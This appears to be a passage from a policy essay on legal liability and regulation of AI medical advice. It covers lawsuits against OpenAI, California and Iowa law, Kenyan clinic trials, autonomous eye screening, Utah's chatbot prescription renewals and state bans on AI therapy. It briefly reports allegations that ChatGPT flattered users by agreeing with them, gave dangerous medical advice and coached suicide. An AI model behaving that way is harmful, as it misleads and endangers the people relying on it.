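OpenAI may do better to argue that advice isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. If courts treat ChatGPT's answers like the text of a book, OpenAI might escape these claims even without a disclaimer.

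Unlike a book, a chatbot responds to one person's symptoms, asks for more information and adapts its advice. Winters's lawyers therefore focus on ChatGPT's design, including its memory, its tendency to agree with users and its failure to end dangerous conversations. A federal judge in Florida accepted a similar distinction in 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide. She allowed claims about defects in the Character.AI app to proceed, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. She also rejected, at that stage, the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

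That was a preliminary ruling about a companion chatbot, and it did not decide what legal effect a medical disclaimer has. The distinction is also hard to apply to Winters's case. ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users may be a design defect, but its statement that his groin pain was harmless looks more like an idea in a book.

If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, the terms of use will probably protect OpenAI less. Users agree to rely on its output at their "sole risk". But in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court explained that strict liability, which doesn't require an injured person to prove carelessness, exists partly so that manufacturers can't define the scope of their own responsibility for defective products. A clear warning could still matter, because it can affect whether the product was defective.

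### Chatbots that seem to have a medical licence

California law already restricts who may use titles and phrases that imply a healthcare licence. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, makes those restrictions enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids these companies to imply, in advertising or in what the system does, that a licensed human is providing the system's advice.

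A clear disclaimer can help a company comply with AB 489. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr Smith" would probably break the law, while one that says it is an AI and gives the same advice might not. The law therefore protects people from mistaking software for a doctor, but it doesn't protect those who know they are talking to software and trust it anyway.

Winters's lawyers argue that ChatGPT implied it had a licence by assessing his condition with a doctor's authority. This argument seems weak under AB 489, because the law concerns advice that appears to come from a licensed person, and Winters told his doctors he had been using ChatGPT. His injury also happened almost six months before the law took effect. Wan died after that date, although ChatGPT may have given some of its advice earlier.

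The lawyers also rely on California's older ban on practising medicine without a licence. If OpenAI broke that law and caused the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, the court would presume negligence, and OpenAI would have to show that it had taken reasonable care. It is harder to say whether software can "practise medicine". A disclaimer doesn't always protect human practitioners. California lets some unlicensed practitioners treat clients if they disclose that they have no licence, but not if they wilfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm.

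### Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI

In October 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. Bird accuses the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages violence and coaches people to commit suicide, as Carolino (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*. Seven other states filed separate suits at about the same time. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

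OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In these statements, OpenAI addressed the accusations about children, the main subject of the suits, but not specifically the one about medical advice.

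A consumer fraud case avoids some of the problems that Winters and Wan's parents face. Iowa's attorney general generally doesn't have to prove that a particular person relied on a false claim, so it matters less whether a user's own decision caused an injury. The court would decide whether OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI's disclaimers are useful evidence that it told people about errors, but the court would have to weigh them against everything else the company said about safety. A warning in the terms of use may not correct an impression that advertising created.

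### When a professional signs off

If a doctor uses ChatGPT and a patient is harmed, the patient's most obvious claim is usually against the doctor or hospital. A court will ask whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have, and following the software's recommendation is unlikely to be a complete defence. OpenAI's terms for clinical organisations require users to exercise independent judgement, which strengthens the company's own position. Many American courts also accept that a drug or medical device manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If courts extend that rule to AI advice, a disclaimer could protect the developer even though the patient never saw it.

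Lawyers similarly remain responsible for their work, whichever tool drafts it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them when challenged. Carolino reports that California's new Senate Bill 574 prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but lets them use it for assistance.

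Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, criticises this kind of arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they no longer understood.

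With an advisory-only system, there is always somebody to blame, because a person has to act on each recommendation. If a doctor had time to check a recommendation and didn't, they deserve some of the blame, and the prospect of blame gives other doctors a reason to check.

Dell'Acqua's model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, the recruiter checks 12% of cases and makes the wrong final decision in 2.2%. If liability doubled the value of a correct decision to the recruiter, they would check 20% of cases, and wrong decisions would fall to 1.1%. Making people responsible could therefore prevent a lot of harm, provided that they can check the AI's advice.

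But the model assumes that checking always reveals the truth and that the recruiter can choose to spend time on it. Elish's argument is strongest where neither is true. The reviewer with 120 cases a day in the earlier example cannot check any of them, however severe the penalty for a mistake. Making that reviewer liable would change who pays without preventing the error. Making the employer pay would be more effective, because the employer can reduce the caseload. The families in the nH Predict lawsuit similarly sued the insurer instead of the doctors who signed the denials.

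A draft bill in Utah from November 2026 would establish when AI developers, doctors and healthcare organisations can be liable for AI errors that harm patients, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026). Such rules could make each of them responsible for what they control, with developers answering for known defects, hospitals for the time they allow for checks, and doctors for the checks they could reasonably have made.

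Patients who use a chatbot at home have no doctor or hospital to share the responsibility. If a "sole risk" clause holds up in court, they are held responsible for their own injuries, even though they are usually less able than a professional to tell when the advice is wrong.

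## Does an advisory limit reduce harm compared with the alternatives?

An advisory limit can be the best policy available even if it fails to prevent a lot of harm. Whether it is depends on the alternatives. A hospital or government could let a system act by itself after testing, or ban the use altogether. It could also leave the decision to a human but require the maker to test the system with real users, follow what happens to them and report incidents.

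### Advice compared with no tool

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and a year's internship. In January 2025 Penda gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to check their notes as they write, though the clinicians still make every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

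*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support tool. A panel of 108 doctors who did not know about AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

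The figures imply that clinicians without AI Consult made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so a clinic with fewer errors would gain less from the tool. The doctors judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement may come from fuller records rather than better care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

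A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure among their patients within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Patient outcome | With AI Consult | Without it |
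|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better (2025 study) | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Treatment failure (later trial) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Death or hospital admission (later trial) | 0.3% | 0.4% |

None of these differences was significant. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures to one more. That makes a large benefit unlikely. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but many primary care patients recover even after a poor decision.

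AI Consult may matter most in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting the referral that confirmed a heart defect. This case shows how the tool can help, but a trial of this size could easily miss a benefit limited to a few such children.

The clinicians also ignored much of the good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. In the Pakistani trial, by contrast, the planted errors misled doctors.

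During the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who saw the red warnings corrected only slightly more of the problems than clinicians who did not see them. Penda then substantially reduced the share of unresolved warnings by coaching its staff, tracking how often each clinician left a warning unresolved, and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

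Penda's ranking resembles the target that STAT reported at naviHealth, because both measure agreement with software. Penda had first reviewed its warnings and found them generally good, which makes the pressure to agree easier to defend. But the ranking also gives clinicians a reason to follow the unsafe 4%.

### Advice compared with the model alone

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the doctors without GPT-4, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

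The doctors therefore had access to a model that outperformed them, but gained little from it. One reason may be that the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own. GPT-4 answered each of the six cases only three times, and its advantage over doctors without AI could be anything from 2 to 30 percentage points.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used systems that are now obsolete, but the results suggest that leaving the decision to a person becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as models improve.

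Wu's experiment with GPT-5.4 showed that newer models have not removed the gap. Better design might narrow it, since warning lights narrowed it for planted errors in Qazi's trial.

All of these comparisons favour the model in one respect, because somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. A fair test of autonomy would have the model collect the information too, since the models in Bean's trial did much worse when they had to get it from members of the public.

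### When a veto stops helping

Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *v* the share of wrong advice that people override, and *s* the share of right advice that they override. Suppose that all mistakes are equally costly and that overriding wrong advice always puts the error right. A human veto then reduces errors only if

$$(1-p)\,v > p\,s, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{v}{v+s}$$

The table assumes that people override 30% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice.

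| Accuracy of the advice | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Right decisions spoiled | Effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45 | 17 | 28 fewer errors |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 12 fewer errors |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | 4 more errors |
| 99% | 3 | 20 | 17 more errors |

The veto stops helping once the system is about 94% accurate. These reviewers are good at telling right advice from wrong, since they override wrong advice 15 times as readily as right advice. For the veto to help with a 99% accurate system, that ratio would have to be more than 99. If a third of their corrections replaced one mistake with another, the veto would stop helping at about 91% accuracy.

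Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. At 95% accuracy, the veto is still worthwhile if the errors it fixes are on average 1.3 times as harmful as those it introduces. At 99%, they would have to be 6.6 times as harmful. A hospital could therefore keep the veto for decisions where a wrong recommendation might kill someone and overriding a correct one would only lead to another test.

The calculation also treats errors as separate events, but every copy of a model can make the same error. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about one combination of drugs, and 1,000 patients would receive it. A veto that catches 30% of errors protects 300 of them. If each override also produces a report, and the developer fixes the fault after ten reports, only about 33 patients receive the advice and about 23 act on it. Most of the benefit comes from the reports. With an autonomous system, nobody overrides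 anything, so the developer has to find the fault through random checks or from patients who have been harmed.

There are reasons besides accuracy to want a person to decide. A patient whose insurer imposes an automated service has not accepted the risk of error, unlike one who chose the service knowing its error rate. Someone who loses a benefit may also be owed an explanation from a person who can change the decision, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

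### Tested autonomy: diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. If it finds no more than mild disease, it recommends another test in 12 months.

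Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Their paper, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, compares the system's decisions with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. The table covers the 819 people with complete results.

| | People | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
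| More than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild disease | 621 | 556 | 65 |

The researchers had set minimum standards before the trial, and the system met them. If it refers a patient unnecessarily, an eye specialist can correct the error, but a patient it wrongly clears may wait a year for the next test. The system's task is narrow, so a trial can cover most of the cases it will handle. That would be much harder for a chatbot that answers any medical question.

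An AI system can find more disease than a more accurate specialist if more patients complete its examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied 164 young people with diabetes in a randomised trial called ACCESS. Everyone offered an autonomous AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If those rates applied to 100 people with diabetic eye disease, software that missed 13% of cases would find about 87, and a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22. Adults may keep more of their appointments, but the comparison shows that the share of patients who receive the usual care matters as much as the software's accuracy.

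### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing autonomy in a less controlled way. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay $4 and ask a chatbot made by Doctronic to renew any of about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month period. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract. The chatbot can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

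Doctronic plans to reduce human review in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that its doctors will check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before sending anything to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that they will check 10% of cases in the second stage. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so the pilot tested an advisory system for at least its first six months.

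Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five months as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 22 |
| AI declined to renew and a doctor agreed | 193 |
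| AI declined to renew and a doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly reported that doctors agreed with its chatbot 97% of the time. That figure seems to count a renewal as agreement if either of two doctors accepted it, since the first doctor agreed only 91% of the time. All the doctors worked for Doctronic and relied on information the chatbot had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. The state has begun an independent review.

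If the second doctors were right, about two thirds of the first doctors' objections were unnecessary. But an unnecessary objection here only led to a request for more information, which is a minor inconvenience compared with a dangerous renewal. This veto could be worth keeping even if it interrupted more good decisions than bad ones.

The pilot is still too small to establish safety. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, published by the radio station KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as one in 200. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit either.

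Doctors object mainly to what can happen when nobody sees the patient. In an April letter recommending immediate suspension, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. High agreement on individual renewals does not rule out this harm, which would come from a missed examination.

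The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state thoroughly vets each company's safety plan and monitors the pilot. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

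### Bans on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy to the public. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work and some advisory support, but they can't let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions by itself. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

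California lawmakers proposed a similar limit in Senate Bill 903. Its author, Steve Padilla, wants to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). The bill would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So (2026), in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The effect of such a rule depends on how thoroughly therapists check the advice, which depends on their caseloads.

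The Illinois law also excludes physicians, so its detailed rules on patient consent apply to psychiatric nurses but not to psychiatrists, as Travis Gilly points out in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Researchers do not yet seem to have measured whether the ban made anyone safer, but it did lead the makers of the therapy app Ash to stop offering it in Illinois. They complained that the law did not restrict general-purpose chatbots. Someone who loses access to a therapy app can still tell ChatGPT about their depression, so the ban could move people from a product designed for therapy to one that isn't. It could also encourage some of them to see a therapist, which would help if they could find and afford one.

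Banning a tool that works deprives people of its benefits. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, people who used Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health treatment, had larger reductions in symptoms than people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the result is stronger evidence for a supervised service than for an ordinary app. Tessa's dieting advice shows that allowing a tool can also be dangerous. A ban makes most sense when nobody has shown that the tool helps, its mistakes can be severe, and people can get help elsewhere.

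### Stronger duties on the maker

Companies in Utah's programme have to report safety and outcome data, publish their findings and face termination if problems emerge, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Governments could place the same duties on the makers of advisory systems. The maker of a consumer health chatbot, for example, could test it with people who have to describe their own symptoms, later ask a sample of users what they did, and publish reports of serious incidents.

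The UK AI Security Institute's trial showed that following up with users is practical. Ordinary users would probably answer follow-up questions less often than the trial's participants did, and the people hurt most might not answer. A company would also need consent to link conversations to hospital records. But even incomplete reports could reveal a repeated error that no single user would recognise.

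These duties would improve the advice and so help patients who cannot judge an answer. Nobody has compared them with a plain advisory limit in a trial, so the argument for them relies on how they work and on partial examples such as Penda, which logged its warnings and reviewed adverse events.

| Policy | Where it helps most | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with a human decision | The person has independent information and time | People follow plausible errors and reject good advice | Fewer clinical errors in Nairobi, no clear effect on patients |
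| Tested autonomy | Narrow tasks where professionals are scarce | Errors repeat without anyone noticing | Good results for eye screening, too little data from Utah |
| Ban | Severe harm, little benefit and good alternatives | People lose help or switch to another tool | No measured effect on patients in Illinois |
| Advice with stronger duties | Many people share one system | Makers may not learn what happened to users | No direct comparison |

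### What the advocates want

Bryan Rotella, a lawyer who works on AI governance, wants Congress to give AI companies legal protection only if they display a prominent disclaimer. In the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, he argues that current notices tell users the product might be wrong but not that it isn't a licensed professional. His proposed notice would appear before the conversation starts and tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice.

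Rotella is right that the two messages differ, and researchers have mostly tested the first. But Ibrahim's banners were also prominent and barely changed what people intended to do. If Rotella's notice worked no better, injured users would lose legal claims and get very little protection in return. Congress could instead shield companies from those claims if they test their products with real users and report the results.

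Supporters of lighter regulation point to people who go without care. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals would not help them. Still, the argument is serious, because a rule that delays a useful service can also cause deaths. Utah could test the argument by comparing missed doses and hospital visits among people who are offered the chatbot and people who aren't.

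Others want people to keep final control. Microsoft's September 2026 draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of the task. Americans seem to want something similar for medical decisions, but not for every task. Tanatarova reports that in an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about 78% were open to AI explaining medical information to patients, and majorities were also content for it to schedule appointments and refill prescriptions. They still wanted people to make the final decisions. The survey measures what people accept, which matters for consent but is little evidence of which arrangement is safest.

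A fourth group would regulate systems by what they do in practice. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

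If the same principle applied to advice, it would cover a chatbot that millions of people use to decide whether to go to hospital, even if its maker says it is not for diagnosis. Regulators would have to decide how much medical use triggers the duties, and a small developer might not know that its users had reached that level.
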